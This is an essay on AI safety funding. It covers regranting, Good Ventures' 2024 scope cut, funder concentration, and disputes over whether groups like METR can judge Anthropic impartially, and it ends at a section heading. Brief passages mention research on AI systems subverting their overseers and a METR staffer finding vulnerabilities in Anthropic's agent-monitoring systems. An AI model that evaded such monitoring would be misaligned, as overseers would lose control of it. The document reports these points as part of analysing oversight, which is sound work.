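Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million for its 2026 programme and hoped for $5 million. The larger version might give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. Manifund also asked some regrantors to pay part of their own budgets. Many of its best regrantors had worked at AI companies. They had good judgment about projects but couldn't easily turn their wealth into cash, though some of them could by 2026.

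Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* gives $50,000 as the 2026 minimum for a self-funded regrantor. The donor chooses the grants, and Manifund handles the agreements and payments, including for grants to individuals and projects that aren't registered charities. Many donor-advised funds, which hold money people have set aside for charity, can't easily make those grants. Manifund can also arrange loans and investments. AISTOF used it to lend $400,000 to Ink & Switch and to invest $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon.

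People who give away their own money aren't strictly regrantors. Each one adds both a new donor and a new grantmaker to the field, which most of the funds started in 2023 struggled to do. But the invitation is aimed partly at people who already influenced Manifund's grants, so it may bring in new money faster than new views on what to fund.

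## 2024: Good Ventures narrows its scope, and what concentration did to the range of research

In June 2024, while the small funds of 2023 were still getting started, Good Ventures, the foundation of the field's largest donors, announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, take on no new causes in the near term. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of those in any one focus area, and it still expected its total giving to grow. The announcement stressed that Good Ventures had made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

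The cut was small in dollars. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025, at least 50% more than the year before, so the 2024 total was at most about $670 million. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, put other donors' share of the 2024 money at about 15% in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). That leaves at most roughly $570 million from Good Ventures. Five percent of that is about $28 million, spread over every cause it supports, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

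### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Neither organisation published a list of the excluded areas. In the forum post that passed on the news, *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Berger gave one example, research on whether AI systems could matter morally (usually called work on digital minds). His staff had wanted to explore it, but Good Ventures didn't plan to fund it. A commenter's unofficial list added wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and gene editing.

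The donors later relaxed the policy. In October 2025 Berger wrote on behalf of Open Philanthropy that Good Ventures was now open to work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and some "macrostrategy" (research on the big questions about humanity's long-term future). Presumably it had turned down some of this work before.

Ordinary technical safety research and mainstream AI policy stayed in scope throughout. Moskovitz said one reason to drop other areas was to give AI safety more of his attention.

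But the 5% figure probably understates the effect. Berger said Open Philanthropy would also set a higher bar for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention, so its staff could fund less even in areas that remained open. He called the reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes, and said the news had sped up his plans to advise other philanthropists.

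### Why the donors pulled back

Good Ventures said it narrowed its scope because it had expanded too quickly. Each new cause took its leaders' time and energy, and they wanted to concentrate on strategies they believed in. Several readers suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that the donors didn't value the work or found it embarrassing.

Moskovitz answered many of them himself, at length. He said he spent some energy on nearly every cause, which was harder when he lacked conviction, and gave insect welfare as an example. After thinking about it for a long time, he still wasn't convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take over. He said the sums were small, but there were more and more areas like this.

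He also felt responsible for what grantees did with the money. He didn't want to see somebody he loathed on a public platform "only to discover I paid for the platform". In the same discussion he wrote that he had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust the community by default, and that he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either.

Reputation was one reason for the narrower scope, but it is hard to say how much it mattered. Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong views about projects that might hurt their public standing or were "weird" in some damaging way. Moskovitz at first agreed, and said research on digital minds could make people think that worries about AI were about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He withdrew the comment when readers thought he was talking only about publicity. He said he cared about the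 moral status of digital minds and would be glad if someone else funded the research.

One reader suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent regrantor, so that it could honestly say it didn't choose the grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that excuse. He gave the example of people in San Francisco who blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney because of a 2019 grant to a group that later backed the attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for the attorney.

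If he's right, regranting can't do much to protect a donor who dislikes controversy. It can still widen the choice of projects if the donor is willing to take the blame, as Tallinn seems to be.

These reasons make concentration partly a cause of the narrowing. Ten donors of similar size could each take on the few odd projects they believed in, but when there is only one donor, every odd project adds to the burden on the same two people, and at some point they will stop taking them on. Moskovitz saw it much the same way. He wanted other donors to share both the funding and the trouble, and said the arrival of the FTX Future Fund had felt like momentum in that direction. After the fund collapsed, he no longer felt that "there will be more of us".

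A commenter pointed out that a dominant funder can restrain projects that would embarrass everyone, but loses that ability as funding spreads out. In the commenter's view, FTX had quickly funded things that looked bad, and Open Philanthropy had suffered for it. The commenter thought more funders and better publicity were desirable but doubted the field would get both.

### Lightcone and the disputed boundary

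Habryka made the sharpest complaints. He argued that Good Ventures had ruled out a set of methods and associations rather than a few causes, so a group connected with the wrong community couldn't get a grant for anything, however useful. If Good Ventures had only left some causes, he reasoned, Lightcone could have kept getting money for its AI safety work.

Moskovitz partly conceded this. He couldn't get to know every grantee, and an earlier attempt to make narrower cuts had failed because he couldn't predict from a grant application which projects he would later regret. He preferred broad rules as the practical alternative, even if they excluded some worthwhile projects.

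That community was the "rationalists", who try to reason better and were among the first to worry about advanced AI. Many of them meet through LessWrong, a forum that Lightcone runs. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), the group's fundraising appeal, says Open Philanthropy could no longer make grants through Good Ventures to projects that did almost any rationalist community building, even as a small part of their work.

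According to the same appeal, most of Open Philanthropy's staff working on AI safety thought LessWrong was very much worth funding. An appeal for donations is not a neutral source, but this one includes some of Open Philanthropy's own data. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people it thought were doing good work what had helped them get there, and estimated the cost of each unit of influence. The estimate was $46 for LessWrong, $88 for the careers service 80,000 Hours, and $223 for CEA and its forum. Such survey answers are rough, and Open Philanthropy used them as only one input, but they make it unlikely that staff had simply decided LessWrong was a waste of money.

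Most of the damage to Lightcone's finances came before Good Ventures' announcement. After FTX's collapse, its annual spending fell from about $8 million to about $3 million during 2023. The loss of Good Ventures then removed one of the obvious ways to recover. SFF was still willing to help, but Lightcone estimated that about half of SFF's recommenders usually had to recuse themselves because they were friends with Lightcone's staff. Tallinn had also helped pay for Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate, and in return planned to pay only half of future recommendations until the withheld half totaled $1.29 million.

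Buterin and McCaleb had each given Lightcone $1 million in 2023, and the writer Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone also took in $1.8 million in 2024 from customers of Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley, and expected $2.6 million in 2025, enough to cover the venue's costs.

### Who replaced the money

*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024), a forum thread posted a few months after the announcement, collected answers from affected groups about how they were doing. The respondents were self-selected, but their answers are the best available evidence.

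| Group and work | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | The Navigation Fund filled the gap through 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | Existing grant ran to the end of 2025; the Navigation Fund planned to cover 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities, insects | The Navigation Fund committed money through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities, digital minds | Some money, but no long-term commitments |
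| Arthropoda Foundation, research on insect sentience | Replaced only part of the money |
| Leaf, a programme for high-school students | No new funder |

The animal groups did best because one foundation, the Navigation Fund, stepped in to fund several of them. This kept them going but left them almost as dependent on a single funder. Open Philanthropy had provided 80% to 90% of the Shrimp Welfare Project's income. A group that gets 85% of its income from one funder has an effective number of funders of at most 1.4, even if the rest comes from many tiny donors, and replacing that funder with another that gives the same share doesn't change the number.

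Leaf's case may not belong with the others. Leaf blamed an Open Philanthropy policy against funding community building among minors, and it's unclear whether that policy resulted from Good Ventures' decision.

No comparable foundation took over funding for the areas closer to AI safety. Digital minds researchers and Lightcone had to raise money from a mix of individuals and smaller funds. Good Ventures had hoped that other donors would fund some of the opportunities it left, leading in time to "more diversified bases of funding", but this depended on each area having a willing donor.

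### How one funder can narrow a field

All this concerns work that a funder openly stopped supporting. Critics also argue more broadly that a dominant funder narrows research even when it cuts nothing, because researchers adapt to it.

Suppose a researcher could propose either of two projects. Any given funder would accept the first kind half the time and the second kind a fifth of the time. With a single funder, the second project has to be 2.5 times as valuable as the first to be worth proposing. If there are *n* funders who decide independently, any of whom could pay for the whole project, the chance that at least one says yes is

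1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

where *q* is the chance that any one of them accepts. With five funders that gives 97% for the first project and 67% for the second, so the second need be only about 1.4 times as valuable. More funders make it less costly to be unfashionable. But if all five rely on the same adviser, their answers aren't independent and the researcher is back in the first situation.

Over time, people who can't get grants for one line of research switch to another or leave the field, and nobody trains their successors. A donor who arrives years later finds few good applicants and concludes that the area lacks talent, although a lack of money caused the shortage.

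Funders also tell researchers what work they want. Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to a call for technical safety proposals, described 21 research areas, with a star beside the favourites and a dagger beside topics that would face "a high bar". Coefficient Giving had drawn up the list with its technical advisers and expected to spend about $40 million in five months, so applicants had good reason to propose work in the starred areas.

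Publishing the list is surely better than making people guess, and 21 areas is a fairly broad range. But it means a handful of people decided which ideas a large part of the field would spend that spring writing up. In 2026 Berger warned his own organisation, Coefficient Giving, against this. He wrote in its annual letter that funders with a strategy can start to treat grantees "almost like subcontractors", and that funding whatever looks cost-effective leaves grantees more room to use what they know.

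### The technical grants of 2024

Few figures show how one funder affected the mix of research. The most useful are in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), which sorts Open Philanthropy's grants by topic and is based on a few hours of work. Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 by October, and 68% of that money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. About $9 million went to everything else, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), robustness and training new researchers.

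| Year | Technical grants other than evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1m |
| 2023 | $43.4m |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8m |

That is an 83% fall in two years. Applying the same calculation to research areas as to funders gives an effective number of at most about 2.2 areas in 2024, and the number would have been that high only if the other 32% had been spread extremely thinly.

Later figures suggest a considerably smaller fall. Coefficient Giving put its technical grants for all of 2024 at $46 million, far above the pace the analysis assumed. Berger reported that roughly $25 million of that went to benchmarks that test AI agents. If the two figures use the same definitions, about $21 million was left for everything else, and the fall since 2022 was closer to two thirds.

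The analysis has other weaknesses. Its author classified most grants by their names alone and acknowledged errors. Multi-year grants make figures for single years misleading, and the grants database generally leaves out grants that Open Philanthropy recommends to other donors. The comparison also starts from 2022, before Open Philanthropy raised its bar for funding.

Even the softer version is a big change. Most of the evaluation money came from one call for proposals, which Open Philanthropy issued because its staff wanted better benchmarks, and the call produced them. Governments and AI companies now use some of the results to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or pandemics. The analysis, however, raised the concern that good tests would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping people from building them.

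The rest of the drop seems to have been partly a mistake, or at least Open Philanthropy came to see it that way. It admitted that it had been slow to expand technical safety work, and the 2026 letter explains what changed its mind. Better AI models had made useful safety experiments easier to run. By early 2025 the staff thought that progress was limited mainly by money and talent, and no longer by a lack of promising approaches.

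The low spending of 2023 and 2024 reflected one team's doubt about what the research could achieve. That doubt affected most of the field's money, whereas if there had been many funders, some would not have shared it. AISTOF kept funding technical work in the meantime, but on a much smaller scale.

This evidence shows that when one funder supplies most of the money, its internal priorities determine how the field's budget is spent. None of it shows that applicants distorted their proposals.

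### Reports of pressure

Evidence that people changed what they said or proposed is mostly testimony.

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, which criticised research on existential risk for leaning too heavily on one contested, technology-centred view of the future. In an accompanying forum post, they described losing friends and collaborators over whether to publish. They said senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy.

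They mainly described other people's fear of funders and reported no threats from funders themselves. That fear may have been mistaken, but fear alone is enough for the mechanism to work. Two authors' account of how colleagues received their paper can't establish how common the fear was.

Habryka said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from working on SFF's software and Lightspeed Grants, which he hoped would attract new donors. He asked for money about 14 months before the discussion, and six months later he learned that Open Philanthropy would fund only LessWrong. If his account is right, the dominant funder made it harder to build alternatives to itself. Another commenter thought the refusal was reasonable, since Tallinn was already paying for SFF and could pay for its tools. Habryka agreed that this wasn't a crazy view, but he minded the discouragement more than the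 refusal. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear about it.

In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claims that a project had to be not only safe for Moskovitz's reputation but obviously so. He said Open Philanthropy's staff didn't talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions. Such a rule would exclude many harmless projects just because they took too long to explain. The hosts warned that the interview was one-sided, and Habryka had lost a major funder, so he isn't a neutral witness.

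The best support for his claim that people had become afraid to pursue unusual work comes from Moskovitz, who accepted in reply that his own decisions had caused "a chilling effect". Moskovitz said he hadn't intended it and promised to try to reduce it.

There is similar agreement about right-of-centre AI policy. In 2025 Coefficient Giving acknowledged that some conservative groups that might do useful work "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". Forum users had argued about how much this limited funding. One listed earlier Open Philanthropy grants to the Niskanen Center, for immigration policy, and to a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union. Neither grant concerned AI, so they are weak evidence of whether a conservative AI policy group could expect support in 2024.

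### Four lines of work

The claim that concentration narrowed research is easier to judge one topic at a time, because a topic can stay small for several reasons. Donors may refuse to fund it, too few people may be able to work on it, or most informed people may think it isn't worth much.

Theoretical work on agents uses mathematics to study what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions or reason about itself. For a long time, this work was done mainly at MIRI. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI for years despite reservations about its research, and the cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 brought in even more, so MIRI was well funded for a small institute. In January 2024, MIRI itself announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

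Money was a problem for some individuals working on theory outside MIRI. A few of them, including John Wentworth and David Lorell, had places at Lighthaven, so Lightcone's troubles could easily have affected them too. But doubt about the value of the work, even among people who had done it for years, explains the field's small size better than one funder's preferences do.

Advocacy for pausing AI development depends on a different set of donors. Tallinn favours strict limits on AI and funds groups that argue for them. The Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 published the best-known open letter calling for a pause, received a very large gift from Buterin. Supporters of a pause therefore had access to some of the largest sums in the field, though small campaign groups did not necessarily.

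Coefficient Giving says it spreads its bets on AI and supports work that seems good in many possible futures. Campaigning for a pause fits that approach badly because it is a bet on one view of the danger. Disagreement about whether a pause would help, or could happen, is enough to explain why the biggest funder gave little to this work. But with only two obvious large sources of money, new groups had few other places to seek funding.

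The case against concentration is strongest in AI welfare. Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore research on digital minds, but the donors said no, and Berger had to appeal for someone else to fund it. Moskovitz thought the area didn't need much money yet. Rethink Priorities, which already worked in the area, believed it had lost significant funding as a result. A few thousand dollars from a Manifund regrantor had supported the research that led to Eleos AI, which suggests that modest sums could make a difference.

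Some people also doubted that the work was worth doing. One commenter on the announcement expected AI systems to suffer little or not at all before they matched human abilities, and thought society could sort out the ethics afterwards with much better tools. Another gave the claim about suffering a 75% chance of being true and didn't find that reassuring. Humans might still be in control for some time after such systems exist, and might want to offer them deals, such as a reward for revealing that they have harmful goals. Offering such deals requires knowing what, if anything, an AI system wants. Someone else objected that an AI system would probably suspect a trick.

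Reasonable people can disagree about that. However, the research was held back in 2024 because the people paid to judge its value couldn't act on their judgement.

Safety donors give little to research on the harms AI causes now, such as unfair or intrusive systems. SFF's Fairness Track, for example, directed only a small part of the money in 2025. This research is better funded than it looks from safety donations alone, because it has its own academic departments and public funders. Counts of safety funding, including McAleese's, usually exclude it by definition. The share from safety donors is small because they mostly want to prevent catastrophes, not because researchers are scarce, since the Fairness Track found many university labs to fund. It would be odd to call this a distortion of research, since donors aren't expected to fund work outside their cause, but that argument is weaker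 when one of the two fields has much more influence on how governments think about AI.

### Rival agendas and shared beliefs

The range of Open Philanthropy's grants is decent evidence against the charge that it imposed a single view. It funded MIRI, whose research it doubted, while also funding academics, think tanks and OpenAI. Its later grantees include Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers, and Theorem, which develops mathematical checks on code written by AI. Someone convinced that one of these approaches is right would probably consider some of the others a waste of time.

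However, they all assume that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that targeted work now can reduce the danger. A funder can readily support people who disagree within that view and have little interest in people who don't share it, so both the defenders and the critics are describing the portfolio accurately.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community maintains a shared outlook. They looked at online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. People learn which questions count as important from the same places that help them find jobs and collaborators. The study explains how a shared outlook spreads, but without a comparison field that has many funders, it can't show how much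 of the agreement results from having so few.

Shared beliefs don't require a dominant funder, and on one account the funding followed from them. Many donors and researchers read the same books and blogs and were convinced before any grants existed. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy have separate fortunes and different tastes, yet both rank AI among their top priorities.

Open Philanthropy repeated its survey in 2023, and Lightcone's appeal reproduces some of the answers. Asked what had mattered most to them, respondents named 80,000 Hours about 125 times, university groups 90 times, conferences 70 times and Open Philanthropy itself 60 times. The last figure may be inflated, since Open Philanthropy chose the respondents and asked the questions. But it has also paid for scholarships, courses and mentoring that brought thousands of people towards the field. A researcher today may sincerely agree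 with the main funder and still have met the idea on a course the funder paid for, so it is hard to separate sincere agreement from the funder's influence.

### Telling the explanations apart

The best evidence would come from a change in funding unrelated to the quality of the research. Good Ventures' treatment of digital minds comes close. It stayed out of the field in June 2024, largely because its donors had limited attention, and became willing to consider the work in October 2025. If good applicants appeared soon afterwards, money had been the obstacle. If few people applied, the obstacle was a shortage of researchers, although some may have left while funding was closed. If independent funders who were free to support the proposals also reviewed and declined them, doubt about their value would be the better explanation. However, AI systems improved a lot over those 16 months, which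 probably made the topic more attractive regardless of the funding change.

Outside experts could also rank a sample of funded and rejected applications without knowing which ones Open Philanthropy had funded, and see whether its choices differed from theirs mainly in quality or in subject. This would miss projects that people never proposed, so somebody would also have to ask researchers what they would work on if they had five years of unconditional salary. If a count of papers showed that grant-dependent researchers moved into evaluations after 2023 much faster than tenured academics did, the funder's preferences probably contributed. The count would have to include forum posts, because much of the field publishes there.

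After Open Philanthropy decided it had been too cautious, its technical grants more than tripled in a single year, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. This is crude evidence, since some of the growth came from new people entering the field and from better AI models to experiment on. But the growth was so fast that the field probably had not been short of fundable researchers the year before.

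## 2023 to 2026: Disputes over the independence of funded groups

Until 2023, most arguments about AI safety funding were among people who worked in the field. Then governments began writing AI rules. Groups that relied on a few donors started advising legislators and inspecting AI companies, and their opponents began asking who funded them.

People in these disputes used "independence" to mean different things. A group has editorial freedom if it can publish findings its donor dislikes without losing funding. It has financial separation if its findings have little financial effect on it or its donor. It has credibility with opponents if people who disagree with it still accept that its conclusions are its own.

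Editorial freedom, financial separation and credibility don't always go together. A university lab with a guaranteed ten-year grant from an oil company has editorial freedom but poor financial separation. A group whose only donor has strong opinions and no investments has financial separation but little editorial freedom. Either group could follow every rule and still lack credibility, because credibility depends on what other people believe.

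### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into AI regulation, and each of his three main allies on AI legislation had a funded fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

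The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for fellows in government. Critics objected that the fellows belonged to a network that wanted Congress to focus on long-term dangers, which might distract it from rules that would restrict AI companies right away. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

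Some effective altruists replied that the report made an ordinary fellowship look sinister. One of them still thought it was fair to ask whether funders who wanted influence inside AI companies might avoid paying for public campaigns against those companies.

A week later, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that some of the city's new AI think tanks wanted limits on the most advanced models or tighter controls on chip exports to China. Such rules would cost AI companies money, so these groups at least weren't simply protecting the industry. But strict rules can also protect established companies from new competitors, so a group's policies don't reveal much about its donors' motives.

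The money often reached these groups indirectly. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million for research on AI governance, and Rethink Priorities funded the new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. According to a person familiar with the matter, the institute was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, another Open Philanthropy grantee. A legislator who heard the same advice from both groups might not have realised that they shared a funder.

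Shared funding can't explain all of the agreement, though. Matsakis also described Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose co-founder said he was paying for it himself, and the AI Policy Institute, which had anonymous donors from technology and finance. A founder of each group had earlier helped run effective altruist student groups or projects. Matsakis considered the AI Policy Institute part of the same ideological tradition as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, even though their reported funding differed.

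### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought against it to demand documents that would show who funded its critics. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, had criticised OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional business. It had also worked on SB 53, a California bill that required more openness from large AI companies and protected whistleblowers. Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI had subpoenaed all his private messages about the bill. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, another group critical of OpenAI, said he had received a nearly identical subpoena.

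Jason Kwon of OpenAI defended the subpoenas in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, saying that Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to learn about possible conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary also said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

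In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Encode's Calvin said that Musk didn't fund the group and that nobody there had ever spoken to him. A news story republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC noted two weaker links to Musk, a brief Encode had filed in his lawsuit and money it had received from the Future of Life Institute, which he advises. Buterin had given the institute more than 60 times as much as Musk gave it in 2015, so a grant from it is poor evidence that Musk was funding Encode.

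A court might reasonably want to know whether a competitor was secretly funding a campaign, but it's harder to see why finding out required all of Calvin's messages about a state bill. Even if OpenAI's motives were proper, the subpoenas gave small groups legal work that a large company could handle much more easily.

The case also suggests that having more donors doesn't always make a group look more independent. An extra donor makes it easier for a group to survive losing one, but also gives opponents another person to investigate. Encode had to account for its connection to a man who advised one of its donors, although he had said nothing about funding Encode.

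### The attacks of 2026

In 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, complained about "propaganda money" behind AI fears. According to Fortune (2025), he mostly meant money from effective altruists. The dispute intensified sharply in September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development. Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Sacks attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups that wanted tougher rules.

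Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to push the military around. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the campaign as a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they led to legislation. Trump's allies also targeted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Curi and Caputo, Axios, 2026). In October, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Amodei compared the badness of adult and infant deaths, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

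Much of this criticism was about effective altruists' beliefs, which would be just as controversial if they had many more donors, but some of it concerned funding. Crozier (2026) argued in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were supporting groups that warned the public about AI. One target was the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has a fellowship programme and publishes the news site Transformer.

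METR, a nonprofit that tests what the most advanced AI models can do, faced similar accusations. Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, and had named METR as an example. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared such evaluators to the researchers who had advised social media companies on disinformation. It objected that METR's head had supported open borders and that METR worked with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government.

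These complaints don't fit together well. If METR serves Anthropic, its ties to a government contractor are a strange concern. The immigration views of METR's head have little to do with whether its tests are accurate. The White House also wasn't opposed to outside evaluators in general. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators.

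SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, made a much more careful case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges began with METR's own admission that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also worked in a building that hosted some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing someone they had dated or lived with, and Gyges thought METR would fail that standard.

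Gyges also objected that METR had about 35 employees to watch a company with thousands, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. More money might solve the staffing problem, but only a law or a binding contract would stop Anthropic from dismissing the evaluators. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors was weak because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

### Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic

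The argument about money rests largely on Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. He took part in the 2021 funding round that Tallinn led, and in early 2025 he reportedly moved his stake, then worth about $500 million, to a nonprofit.

The rise from there to the billions that the press expected by the time of the listing isn't surprising, given how much the company's valuation grew. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, and by October its planned listing could have valued it at $2 trillion. Each share would then be worth up to about five times as much as in February, or somewhat less once the company had issued new shares.

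The transfer reduced Moskovitz and Tuna's conflict of interest, since they no longer stand to profit personally from those shares. It does less to answer critics who worry about the grants, because it tied the money available for grants more closely to Anthropic's success. A nonprofit can use gains on its shares only for its charitable purposes, while a private owner may or may not give them away.

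### Can these groups judge Anthropic fairly?

The charge that groups funded by Good Ventures can't judge Anthropic impartially has four premises:

1. Good Ventures has more money to give if Anthropic does well.
2. The group needs Good Ventures' money.
3. The group's findings can change what Anthropic is worth.
4. The group therefore treats Anthropic gently, or its funder chose people who would.

The first premise is basically true. A comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* implies that Moskovitz was worth roughly $10 billion in early 2026. A stake worth billions is a large part of the couple's resources, even though they have other wealth.

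The second premise applies to some groups more than others. It clearly applies to Transformer, which says Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. METR is much less dependent. The many supporters it names include the Audacious Project, the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures.

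Some of their money reached METR anyway. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspected that everyone had expected the money to end up at METR, but admitted having no proof. In August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If that total included the RAND money, it made up about 14%, and losing it would hurt METR but METR could survive.

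METR also lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are mostly Tallinn's money. Critics have paid less attention to this link than to a grant that came through RAND, though it is more direct. Anyone who considers an investor's money disqualifying should be at least as concerned about it.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Suppose Good Ventures' stake is worth $5 billion and a harsh report reduces Anthropic's value by 1%. Good Ventures loses $50 million. Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, so a group that receives $10 million a year gets 0.5% of its grants. If the group would have received the same fraction of the lost money, the report costs it

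$50 million × 0.005 = $250,000

spread over however many years Good Ventures takes to spend the stake. Few groups would hide an important finding for that. If the report offended the donor so much that the group lost its grant, it would lose $10 million every year, but that danger would exist even if the donor owned no Anthropic shares.

If Anthropic's value halved, Good Ventures would lose $2.5 billion, and many groups across the field would have to cut staff at the same time. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies was "becoming a derivative" of those companies' valuations. This dependence is a good reason to worry about how long the scrutiny can last, but it gives any particular evaluator only a small reason to cheat.

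It is unclear which findings would hurt the share price. In a November 2026 report, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. That finding would frighten someone worried about losing control of AI but might delight an investor. Critics also disagree about the direction of the bias. Sacks thinks these groups exaggerate the danger, while Gyges thinks METR can't be a serious check on Anthropic.

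The fourth premise matters most and has the least evidence for or against it. METR has published findings that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. This counts only somewhat in METR's favour, because Anthropic had agreed to the test and could fix the problems.

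Transformer has written critically about its own donor. In the article that disclosed its dependence on Coefficient Giving, it also warned that Anthropic employees' donations could spread one worldview, and questioned whether Coefficient Giving was a good enough guide for new donors. It reported that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her campaign "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving had already admitted to having blind spots, so publishing some of this took only moderate courage, though a funder that demanded loyalty would presumably have objected to the article.

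Elmore's accusation is about a grant her group never got. Coefficient Giving may have rejected it to protect Anthropic or because it doubted that a pause would work, and outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone. Lightcone did lose Good Ventures' support, but apparently because of its rationalist ties rather than anything it had found out about Anthropic.

Softened findings are even harder to detect, because readers see only the final version. The best comparison would be for several evaluators with different funders to run the same tests on models from Anthropic and its competitors. If METR consistently gave Anthropic better marks than the others did, that would be evidence of bias. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, also stressed repeatable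 tests and expertise.

### A company can limit its evaluator too

Gyges's strongest points concern METR's dependence on Anthropic itself. METR has never taken cash from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free access to their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Gyges thought the access was worth many millions of dollars. METR can't easily turn it into salaries, but replacing it would be expensive, so METR does depend on the companies that provide it.

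Anthropic also controls what METR can see. In October 2026, it brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them equipment and access to internal tools. METR would publish its conclusions, but Anthropic could require it to remove certain sensitive information.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the parts missing from METR's November report. White (2026), writing for Anthropic, replied that the removed information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers. She refused to give the committee the full version but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

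Her explanation is reasonable, since the report described how Anthropic develops its models. But Parliament had to trust both the company and an evaluator whose access the company controlled. The committee would have received the same redacted report even if all of METR's money had come from funders with no connection to Anthropic.

### Rules that protect independence

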